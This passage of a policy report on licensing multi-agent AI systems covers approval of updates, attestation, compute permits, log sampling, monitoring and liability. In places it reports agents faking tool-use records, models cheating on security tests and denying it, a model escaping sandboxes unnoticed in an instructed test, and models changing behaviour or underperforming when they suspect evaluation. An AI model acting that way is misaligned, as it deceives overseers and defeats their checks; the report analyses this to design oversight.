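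In the FAA's draft, a system is composable if adding a new application doesn't invalidate anything already verified about the others. The computers achieve this by giving each application a fixed share of resources, keeping applications apart and containing faults. An applicant can then test each application separately, without repeating every test on the complete system.

A company can partly isolate AI agents from each other by giving each one its own sandbox, storage and computing allowance, much as iFood runs its maintenance agents in isolation. But the hospital service can't keep its agents fully apart, because the specialists have to read the coordinator's instructions and the coordinator has to read their reports. A new model in one group can therefore invalidate tests of another, so evidence about group behaviour shouldn't carry over automatically.

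### China's filing and registration

China already has separate procedures for AI services and for applications built on them, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a safety assessment and complete a filing. The provincial office passes the filing to the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If a public application directly calls a model that has already been through this process, the application's provider can complete a simpler registration with the local office instead.

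Although it is called a "filing", the procedure works much like a licence, because a provider has to complete the assessment and the filing before launch. Its purpose differs from that of the licences discussed so far. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that providers must respect "socialist core values" and avoid content that the authorities prohibit.

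Approval of the model does not automatically cover the application. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal commentary, describes a company that added a filed model to its product and assumed that it needed no further permission. Local officials told it to complete the missing procedure. Registration mainly covers who operates the application, which model it calls, what service it provides and how the operator handles safety, so it is close to a review of how the application differs from the approved model. According to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), which reproduces an official notice, the application must also display the model's name and its filing or launch number.

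The latest official totals are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals from ten months earlier.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
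| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Yicai |

Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings rose by two-thirds. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications and the national regulator completed 133 filings. The lighter procedure therefore seems to be keeping many applications out of the national queue. But we can't tell from the totals how many applications should have registered. In April the regulator began a campaign against abuses of AI, with missing filings and registrations among its first priorities. Mondaq reports that the first stage dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, though for violations of many kinds.

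The same notice records only one change to an existing filing in September and October, when more than 1,100 services had filings. Developers update their models far more often than that, so either most updates don't count as changes to the filing or companies don't report them.

The Chinese scheme is also a poor template for licensing systems with many agents. Its lighter procedure depends on whether the application calls a filed model, and the public notice lists the model but not the tools, the scaffold or the other agents. The hospital service would probably fall outside the scheme, because code maintenance is unlikely to influence public opinion.

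### When a change needs fresh approval

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

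Suppose the hospital service counted as high-risk. It would not need a new assessment if a new version of the code editor fixed a crash. It would probably need one if the company added an unplanned email tool, because the tool would affect the service's security. It would also need one if the company started using the agents to decide which patients to see first, because that is a new purpose, even if no software had changed.

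The word "planned" is the weakness in the definition. A company could write in its first application that it may replace either model with any better one, and then argue that it had planned every later replacement. An assessor should accept a planned change only if the plan states the limits of the change and how the company will test it.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, and a proposed delay would move this to December 2027. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, which began the effort to delay these duties, would also reduce some paperwork but would not change the definition of substantial modification.

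The date affects updates because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company with an old product would have a reason to describe every update as minor. For a service that changes every few days, the exemption could end within a week or last for years, depending on how officials interpret "significantly".

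Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model can become its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. If the model doesn't pose systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document its own training data but not the original developer's.

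A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. Suppose the code-maintenance company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of hospital code. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6×10^18 FLOP, about 1/330,000 of the 2×10^24 FLOP that would make the company a provider. Yet fine-tuning on that scale can weaken a model's safety training. New tools or instructions can also change the model's behaviour, and adding them uses no training compute.

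China has published no such number. Mondaq suggests that ordinary changes to prompts, workflows or connected documents usually leave an application on the registration route, while substantial retraining may require a new filing. The relevant questions are whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed substantially, and whether the company now controls the model and is responsible for its output. These questions identify risky changes better than a compute threshold does, but a company can't be sure of the answers in advance. A licensing authority could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report any change to the weights, then using tests to decide how much review each change needs.

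### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application for the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, give a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

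For example, if software looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, the plan could let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, provided that the retrained version detects at least as many strokes and raises no more false alarms. The plan couldn't let the manufacturer add tumour detection, because that would be a new use.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

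An integrator would find such a plan harder to follow than the maker of the brain-scan software would. The maker decides when to retrain its own model, while the hospital service receives changes from as many as eight suppliers. A supplier may describe a new version as a "bug fix" without knowing that an agent relied on the old behaviour. In its draft, the FAA tells everyone involved in modular avionics to agree on how they will communicate changes and analyse their effects at each level. The part licence should require the same of AI suppliers, because the integrator can't classify a change it doesn't know about.

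### A year of updates

Suppose each of the service's eight components has two approved versions. The authority has issued 16 part approvals, but the versions can form 2^8 = 256 configurations. At $240,000 per full leak test, testing every configuration would cost about $61 million.

Software testers reduce this kind of cost by choosing configurations that each cover many combinations of versions. The components form 28 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of versions, for 112 in all. Six well-chosen configurations include all 112 and would cost $1.4 million to test. Twelve would include every combination of versions for any three components and cost $2.9 million. The method can still miss a fault that occurs only when four particular versions are used together.

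Approving fewer configurations would take less work. If the company always updates its components one at a time in the same order, it passes through only nine configurations on the way from all the old versions to all the new ones. The authority could list those nine in the licence and forbid the other 247. Aviation has the same problem, and the FAA warns that some combinations of hardware and software versions will not be approved for flight. It strongly recommends that the system monitor its own configuration and that the aircraft not leave with an invalid one.

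The count also leaves out the time during an update when some agents may run the old version of a component while others run the new one. If each of the eight components can be old, new or mixed, there are 3^8 = 6,561 combinations. The licence should therefore let only one component change at a time, and require each agent to finish its current repository before it switches versions.

Suppose that each supplier releases an update every six weeks. The service would face about 69 changes a year, or one every five days. If the authority took 30 days to review each, five or six applications would always be waiting. Running the $240,000 test every time would cost $16.6 million a year. Across 300 services of this size, there would be nearly 21,000 changes a year, which no authority could examine individually.

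The company and the authority could agree on a plan like this one:

| Change | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Editor, test runner or search tool: a fix that leaves permissions, inputs and outputs alone | Approved in advance if automatic tests pass |
| Email tool: a new layout or faster delivery | Approved in advance if the tool still blocks unlisted addresses |
| Any component: fewer permissions, or a return to an earlier approved configuration with no known security flaw | Approved in advance |
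| Scaffold or coordinating program: a fix that doesn't affect instructions, memory, links or the creation of agents | Approved in advance if a short group test passes |
| Scaffold or coordinating program: new instructions, shared memory or links | New group tests |
| Either model: new weights or safety filters | New group tests, and a valid part licence for the new version |
| Any tool: access to new data, money or outside systems | New tests, and a review of every assumption it affects |
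| The service: a new purpose | New application |

The four tools account for about 35 of the 69 changes, the scaffold and coordinating program for 17, and the two models for 17. If nine-tenths of the tool updates and half of the updates to the scaffold and coordinating program fit the plan, about 40 changes a year would need no new permission, and the other 29 would need new tests. The company could group these 29 into four releases a year and test each release once, which would cost $960,000 instead of the roughly $7 million it would cost to test each change separately.

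The short group test can be much smaller than the full test because it only needs to detect a large change in behaviour. If 300 runs of the full team produce no cheating, the company can be 95 per cent confident that cheating occurs in less than 1 per cent of runs of that kind. At $8 a run, this costs $2,400. The short test would catch a jump like the one in Vaid's experiments, but it could easily miss a doubling in the rate of very rare leaks, so each quarterly release still needs the full test.

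Quarterly releases place a burden on suppliers. The invented part licence required a model's developer to give 30 days' notice of a new version, but an integrator that tests once a quarter may need the old version for another three or four months. The part licence should require the developer to keep the old version available for that long.

Urgent security fixes can't wait for the next release. The licence could let the company install one immediately, provided it informs the authority within 24 hours and completes the group tests within two weeks. The company would have to switch off any function that it couldn't fix without giving agents new permissions.

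Small changes can also add up. If the plan lets each update raise the rate of leaks by up to 5 per cent over the previous version, the rate could reach seven times its starting level after 40 updates. Every test should therefore compare the new version with the configuration in the original licence.

### Agents that change without an update

An agent's behaviour can change even when its components stay the same, because many agents keep notes from earlier tasks and adjust to feedback. Suppose the coordinator records in February that one hospital's tests often fail for no good reason and that agents can ignore them. The hospital repairs its tests in March, but the note remains. In May the agents ignore a real failure and install a harmful update, even though the service still matches its approved list of components.

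The AI Act recognises that a system may adapt after deployment, but it is unclear when adaptation becomes a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on this by early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They recommend that the provider start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

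Their conclusion applies only to untraceable drift, so it doesn't amount to a ban on agents that learn. The hospital service could make much of its drift traceable by saving a copy of the agents' notes every day and recording which notes each agent read. Staff investigating the May failure could then find the February entry and the updates it had influenced.

Records can explain a failure only after it happens, so the licence should also require regular tests. Once a week, the company could run the short group test twice, first with the agents' current notes and then with the notes they had when the authority approved the service. If the agents did clearly worse with the current notes, the company would restore an earlier copy of the notes and look for the cause. Running both tests every week would cost about $250,000 a year. A smaller company could instead clear the notes every night, but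 its agents would have to relearn each hospital's systems every morning.

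## Checking that a running system matches its licence

Weekly tests help the company notice when its agents drift, but the authority has to confirm that the service running in a hospital is still the one it approved. Suppose the hospital licence keeps three limits from the illustrative schedule: eight listed components, 200 agents at once and 1,909 links. The authority needs different evidence to check each limit.

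| Claim in the licence | Evidence | Who holds it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight listed components | Fingerprints of files; attestation by the hardware | Integrator, suppliers, cloud provider | Outsiders can rarely check a model on its supplier's own servers |
| 200 agents and 2×10^20 FLOP a day | Start log; usage records; bills | Integrator, model suppliers, cloud provider | Each supplier sees only its own share |
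| 1,909 links | Message log; network records | Integrator, cloud provider | A log can omit messages, and network records don't show what a message means |

The integrator holds most of this evidence and has the most to lose from a bad result. So a record that another company keeps for its own reasons, such as a cloud provider's bill, is often more useful to an inspector than a detailed report from the integrator.

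### Which components are running

The authority can start with its own register, which would link each system licence to the part licences it relies on and give the version and fingerprint of every part. (A fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the number.) If the code model turned out to have a fault, officials could use one search to find all 300 services that use it. They could also compare the register with the developer's customer list. If the developer supplied 320 services that need a licence and only 300 were in the register, 20 might be operating without one.

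The closest existing example of a full register is China's public list of registered applications, which names the model behind each application. A full register would need a confidential section, because publishing which hospital runs which version of which tool would help attackers.

A register records only what companies have declared. To check a declaration against the running software, an inspector can use attestation, which works roughly like this:

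1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. When the service starts, the chip loads the software into a protected area and calculates its fingerprint.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together. Because the number is new, the company can't send a copy of an earlier answer.
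5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the register.

The hardware for this is on sale. Google and Amazon rent out machines with protected areas, and Nvidia offers the feature on its H100 and B200 chips. But Ansari found from the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock that none of the four provides attestation to customers who use a model through its ordinary interface. Ansari expects that they could do so within two or three years, and blames product decisions more than missing technology. One technical gap did remain in April 2025, when Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that Nvidia's version could not yet cover a job spread over several chips, as jobs that run large models usually are.

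The hospital service could therefore attest its scaffold, coordinating program and tools today if it ran them on suitable machines. For a model on a supplier's server, the inspector would have to take the supplier's word.

Researchers have prototyped stronger forms of evidence. One is a certificate attached to every output that ties the output to the input, the model's weights and the hardware. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer but doesn't reveal the model. Ansari notes that such proofs exist for small models, but for a frontier model they would cost orders of magnitude more than a business could afford.

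Even perfect attestation proves only that the right files are running. It would not have revealed the coordinator's outdated note about failing tests unless the fingerprint covered the agents' notes too. A model that learns continually would be even harder to check, because its weights, and therefore its fingerprint, would change with use. Goemans and colleagues describe the current generation of language models as largely static, so this is mostly a future problem.

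### Telling one agent from another

Fingerprints can't distinguish between the 180 agents that run the same model in the same scaffold. To find out which of them installed a harmful update, an investigator needs an identifier for each running copy. The fixed program that starts agents could give each new one a number, a signing key, an expiry time and the service's licence number, and the gateways could reject any message without a valid signature. The signatures are reliable evidence only if the keys are protected. If two agents can read the same key, a signature made with it no longer shows which one acted.

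The Stop Rogue AI Act, a proposal from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would encourage something similar across the United States. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that have AI agents on their networks. According to Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would explain how to:

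- find every agent and keep a continuous inventory of them;
- verify who built and operates each one, with better evidence than the vendor's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, hidden instructions in the text they read, and behaviour outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the inventory would be machine-readable and the standards would cover tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

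Under the bill, nobody would test an AI agent before it started work, and no authority could refuse it permission. That makes the bill closer to a number plate than to "a driver's license on every AI agent", which is how Gottheimer describes it in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

The inventory would still be useful to a licensing authority, because the organisation whose network the agents use would keep it. In the example, the hospital would keep it, and an inspector could compare it with the integrator's list. The lists wouldn't match exactly, because the hospital sees only the agents that connect to its own systems, but any agent that appeared only on the hospital's list would need an explanation.

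The bill is a long way from becoming law. Gottheimer's office says it was introduced on 9 September, but a few days later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it among bills that sponsors had announced but not formally introduced.

### How much is running

Claims about scale are the easiest to check, because suppliers charge for usage. All four providers in Ansari's study already meter every request, including the tokens a model uses for reasoning. On the earlier assumption of 50 tokens a second, 200 agents working all day would produce 864 million tokens. If the two model suppliers recorded 1.3 billion that day, the company would be running the equivalent of about 300 agents.

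The total can reveal an excess but can't prove compliance, because four hundred agents that spent half their time waiting for tools would also produce 864 million tokens. The inspector should therefore ask the suppliers how many different agents made requests in the same few minutes, which they could count if every request included its agent's identifier.

A supplier can also enforce a limit. The providers cap how often each customer may send requests, and Anthropic's published caps range from 50 a minute for its lowest tier to 4,000 for a much higher one. If each of the 200 agents made a request every ten seconds, the service would send 1,200 a minute. The licence could require the suppliers to cap the company's combined total at 1,500 requests a minute. The company then couldn't run 2,000 equally busy agents on those accounts, whatever its own log recorded.

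It could open other accounts, so the authority also needs cloud customer checks. Banks have to identify their customers, and researchers have proposed that cloud providers do the same for anyone who rents a lot of computing power. Ansari finds that the large providers verify account holders and can trace requests to them, but that this falls short of a bank's checks. The idea began with training runs, where a provider deals with a few large customers for months at a time. Running agents involves vast numbers of small automated requests, and nobody has worked out in much detail how the checks would apply to them. A simple start would be to put the licence number on every account and have providers report large accounts that run agents without one.

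Providers don't keep their records for long. By default, OpenAI deletes its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days, and it keeps none for some customers by arrangement. Google's standard retention period is 90 days. The illustrative licence requires 12 months of message logs, so the integrator would have to keep those itself. Providers could keep daily usage totals for the full year with little risk to anyone's privacy, since the totals contain no messages.

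Site inspection is an older method, already used in aircraft factories and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. At a data centre, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list, look at how the machines are connected and read the electricity meter. A hundred H100 chips draw about 70 kilowatts at full load, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the equipment and cooling. An operator that declared 100 chips but drew a megawatt would have to explain the difference.

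A visit shows the building on only one day, though, and an inspector can't see whose work a chip is doing. Electricity figures won't help, because none of the providers measures energy use per request. For an integrator that rents everything, an office visit may be useful mainly for interviewing staff and watching how carefully they approve changes.

### Chips that need a permit

All these methods detect an excess afterwards. The chips that Keep the Future Human describes would prevent it by refusing to work without a current permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), calls this offline licensing. A metered version might work like this:

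1. The operator asks for a permit and sends whatever the licence requires, such as the latest usage report.
2. The authority writes a short file with the chip's serial number, an amount of computing, an expiry date and a sequence number, and signs it with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature, the serial number and the date. It also checks that the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted, so that nobody can use a permit twice.
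4. A protected meter inside the chip counts the operations it performs.
5. When the chip has used its allowance or the permit expires, it stops until the operator loads a new one.

On the rough assumptions used earlier, the hospital service would need about seven H100-class chips. The daily limit of 2×10^20 FLOP comes to 1.4×10^21 a week, so each chip would get a weekly permit for 2×10^20. A chip running nonstop would use about 1.8×10^20 a week, 10 per cent less than its permit allows. If the company installed 20 more chips of this kind, they would not run until it obtained permits for them.

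A short-lived permit gives the authority more control but makes the hospital more dependent on the authority's computers. If the operator could renew two days early, a one-day failure at the authority would do no harm. A stolen signing key would be a bigger worry, because the thief could issue permits to anyone. An attacker who stopped the authority from issuing permits could, within a week, shut down every data centre that relied on them.

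The permit also limits only the amount of computing. Counting a chip's operations doesn't show whether they are being used to repair a hospital's software or to attack it.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more elaborate design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which could check more than a total. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could inspect everything going in and out. That processor could enforce rules, such as requiring a valid licence for any job above a certain size. It could also combine figures from many chips to prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. If the processor did not install an update regularly, for example every three months, it would block the chip. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable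 the chip.

Limits on connections between chips could stop a company from turning a data centre licensed for running agents into one for training. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, and a chip that will connect only to others on an approved list can't join a larger cluster. These limits would do almost nothing to control messages between agents, which carry far less data. At two kilobytes each, the 25,920 messages that the illustrative licence allows through the gateways in a day would total about 52 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video.

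| Mechanism | What companies already use or are building | What was only a proposal in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metered permits | Remote locks on features of some data-centre processors | Government permits for a set amount of computing |
| Flexible guarantees | Protected areas that encrypt data and attest software | A sealed enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules |
| Limits on connections | Encrypted traffic between servers | A list in each chip of the others it may join |

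No AI chip on sale appears to need a government permit to run, and sources disagree somewhat about how hard it would be to make one. Keep the Future Human argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and points to the remote locks manufacturers already use. O'Gara and colleagues list unsolved problems, above all protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. These positions are mostly compatible. A remote lock that stops ordinary customers from using a feature they haven't paid for would probably also stop the hospital company from exceeding its permit, but it might not stop a state that can take chips apart in a laboratory.

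### Which messages pass between the components

The main evidence about communication is the message log, and the company that has to obey the rules keeps it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering one message changes every fingerprint that follows. If the company sent the latest fingerprint to the authority every hour, an inspector could recalculate the chain months later and see whether anyone had edited the log.

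The method doesn't help if the entry was false when the software wrote it, or if there was no entry at all, and both have happened. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that investigators of the Hugging Face incident evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully faked records of tool use in about 7 per cent of them. The investigators described the faking as small-scale, but it is still a good reason to have the gateways and the scaffold write the log where no agent can change it.

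Signatures from the model's supplier can help too. Anthropic signs the reasoning that its models produce before they call a tool, and Google also signs the calls. One of Google's models rejects the next request in a conversation if a required signature is missing. But Ansari points out that only the supplier can currently use these signatures to verify its model's output, so an inspector would need the supplier's cooperation.

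The cloud provider's network records offer a separate check. They can show that one machine sent data to another at a certain time, even if the provider can't read the data, so they may reveal a link that isn't in the licence. They won't show communication between agents through a shared file on the same machine.

An inspector can also work backwards from results. Suppose the hospital's computers record 412 software installations in a month, but the message log contains instructions for only 409. Without reading any private messages, the inspector has found three installations that somebody has to explain.

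Asking the agents is much less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated on some of them. When the testers asked about it, the models admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). An agent's denial would therefore be very weak evidence that the system complies, though an admission would be worth following up.

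### How many messages to read

People can't read every message, so inspectors would take a random sample. If a share p of messages breaks the rules and an inspector reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

As in the leak tests, a sample of about 3/p messages has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that breaks the rules, where p is the share of all messages that do. The sample needed is 299 messages if 1 per cent break the rules, and about 30,000 if 0.01 per cent do.

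In the illustrative licence, staff read 1 per cent of gateway messages, or about 260 on the busiest permitted day. If 1 per cent of all messages broke the rules, staff would probably see a violation by the second day, but if only 0.01 per cent did, it could take them nearly four months. In both cases, about 300 forbidden messages would have gone through before staff had a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. That may be acceptable if the messages are in an unapproved format, but detection would come far too late if each one contained a hospital password. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often a minor rule is broken, but does little to prevent a serious breach.

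The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every violation in the sample. If they notice only one in ten, they need ten times as many messages, or about 3,000 at a violation rate of 1 per cent. The authority can measure the share they catch by planting harmless violations. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the required sample rises from 299 to about 375. Deliberately concealed violations will be harder to spot than planted ones, so the sample probably needs to be larger still.

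Sampling a log can't reveal forbidden messages that aren't in it. In the Hugging Face incident, an inspector who sampled only the approved channels would have missed the agents' message board. Inspectors should therefore combine random sampling with checks for missing records and targeted reading of the messages most likely to matter, such as the coordinator's instructions and anything sent shortly before a failure.

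### Using AI to watch AI

One AI model now commonly reviews another's actions, and often the reasoning text the other model writes as it works. An AI monitor can read all of this material. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well observers can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these is models' need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. As that need declines, monitors that rely on this reasoning have less to read. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, explains that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written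 working, mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI had told the model to escape and had switched off its safeguards, so the result measures its ability to escape unnoticed, not how often it would do so in a hospital.

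The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. This is encouraging for a licensing authority because it suggests that strict permissions block most violations and force the rest to take a form that a monitor is likely to notice. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

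### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence for a licence comes from tests, and recent figures support Kaplan's warning that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-deployment testing in which, according to Ifeng, Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96 per cent of runs considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading that reasoning.

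A model may consider that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic checked separately for changes in behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. A forum user, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little idea of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, and a licensing authority would need that information. The test results would still be useful if the model merely became more talkative, but they would be too optimistic if it became more careful with passwords.

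The 30,000 leak-free trials described earlier gave 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate was below one in 10,000. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of those trials and, in the worst case, never leaked when it was suspicious. Only the other 1,200 trials would then be evidence of its normal behaviour, and they would support a limit of only about one in 400 at the same confidence. The hospital service could therefore pass with a real leak rate about 25 times the licensed maximum.

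Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure behind them. Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its measurements show, and that a model could deliberately underperform.

An authority can depend less on such tests in two ways. It can compare a sample of the agents' completed real work with their behaviour on similar test tasks. A clear difference would mean that the test results were unreliable. The authority can also rely more on fixed permissions, such as the separation of code from email, because they hold whether or not the model recognises a test.

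### Privacy, confidential work and borders

Checking a system's real work requires reading it, and a hospital's messages may include patients' details that an agent copied from a test file. Ansari notes that checking individual requests intrudes on users much more directly than checking training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. The authority can reduce the intrusion by having software search the logs on the hospital's own computers and report only suspected violations, though somebody would still have to read those.

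In confidential computing, the protected area that lets a chip attest its software also prevents the cloud provider from seeing inside. The provider could confirm how long the hospital service ran and how many chips it used, but not what its agents wrote. For confidential workloads, the authority should therefore require the approved software to include the logging program, so that attestation proves it was running too.

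When a system runs on several clouds, no single provider's records cover all of it. If the company is licensed to run 200 agents, 100 with each of two providers, but runs 200 with each, neither provider sees more than the licensed total. Only someone who adds their figures together would find 400 agents. The common licence number on every account would make this check routine, as long as both providers reported to the same authority.

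Inspectors may not be able to check a component that runs abroad. They have no right to enter a foreign data centre, so the licensing authority would need an agreement with its counterpart there. It might not know which country to ask, because providers' regional records show where a request entered the network and where the provider routed it, but don't prove where the chip that processed it was. O'Gara and colleagues suggest chips that could verify their own location, mainly to enforce export controls. The same feature would help a licensing authority locate a component.

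Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI in use and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial service. That finding assumes that the operator cooperates and that users have limited skills. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five.

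The hospital company is much closer to the cooperative operator than to the hostile state, but most of the checks still depend on a cloud provider or model supplier with its own records. If the company bought its own machines and ran open-weight models on them, no outside party would bill it, record its usage or cap its requests. The authority would then need attestation, sealed meters and unannounced visits, or it could make using a licensed data centre a condition of the licence.

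## Assigning responsibility and withdrawing licences

Suppose an inspector finds that the hospital service has emailed patients' details to a stranger. The fault could lie with the cloud provider, any of the eight suppliers, the integrator or the hospital, and each has a reason to blame another. A licensing law should therefore specify in advance who must fix each kind of failure.

### Who answers for what

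The simplest rule is that each company is responsible for what it controls. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work, here the hospital.

| Company | Licence | Failures it answers for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre operator | Data-centre licence | Break-ins to its machines, false usage records, failure to stop a system when ordered |
| Model developer | Part licence | False test results, faults it knew about and didn't disclose, theft of the weights |
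| Supplier of an agent or tool | Part licence | A broken guarantee, or a change without notice |
| Integrator | System licence | Parts that don't fit together, group behaviour, and anything no other company answers for |
| Deployer | None, unless it changes the system | Use for another purpose, careless approvals, accidents it doesn't report |

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act already divides duties along the supply chain of a high-risk system. A deployer, distributor or other company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital started using the agents to rank emergency patients, for example, it would become the provider. The original provider must still cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into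 a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not.

This works well if the integrator knows its suppliers. But an agent that finds another company's agent through A2A may add a new supplier within seconds, before anyone can negotiate an agreement.

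### When one company's agent delegates to another's

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that liability law is still designed for one developer, one deployer and one agent. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But if agents from three companies interact and cause harm, the law doesn't settle which company has to pay.

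Imagine that the coordinator asks an outside agent to convert some old files, and that agent delegates half the work to a third company's agent. The converted files then corrupt a hospital database. Srinivasan finds a problem with each of the usual legal routes:

- **Component parts.** Courts would have to decide whether the coordinator's developer assembled the product, although it never specified which outside agents to use.
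- **Responsibility for an employee or agent.** An employer can be liable for what its staff do at work, but that depends on someone having authorised them. Here no person authorised the chain of delegation.
- **Joint responsibility.** The hospital would have to show what each company contributed to the damage, and most systems don't record enough of what passes between agents.

Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff, listing the agent that acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. Legislators would then choose a rule for dividing the damages.

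The choice of rule matters most when one of the companies can't pay. Suppose the hospital loses $3 million, and the evidence shows that the integrator was 50 per cent at fault, the second company 30 per cent and the third, which is bankrupt, 20 per cent. If each company pays only its own share, the hospital recovers $2.4 million. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the full $3 million from either solvent company, and those two split the bankrupt company's $600,000 share. Srinivasan's third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

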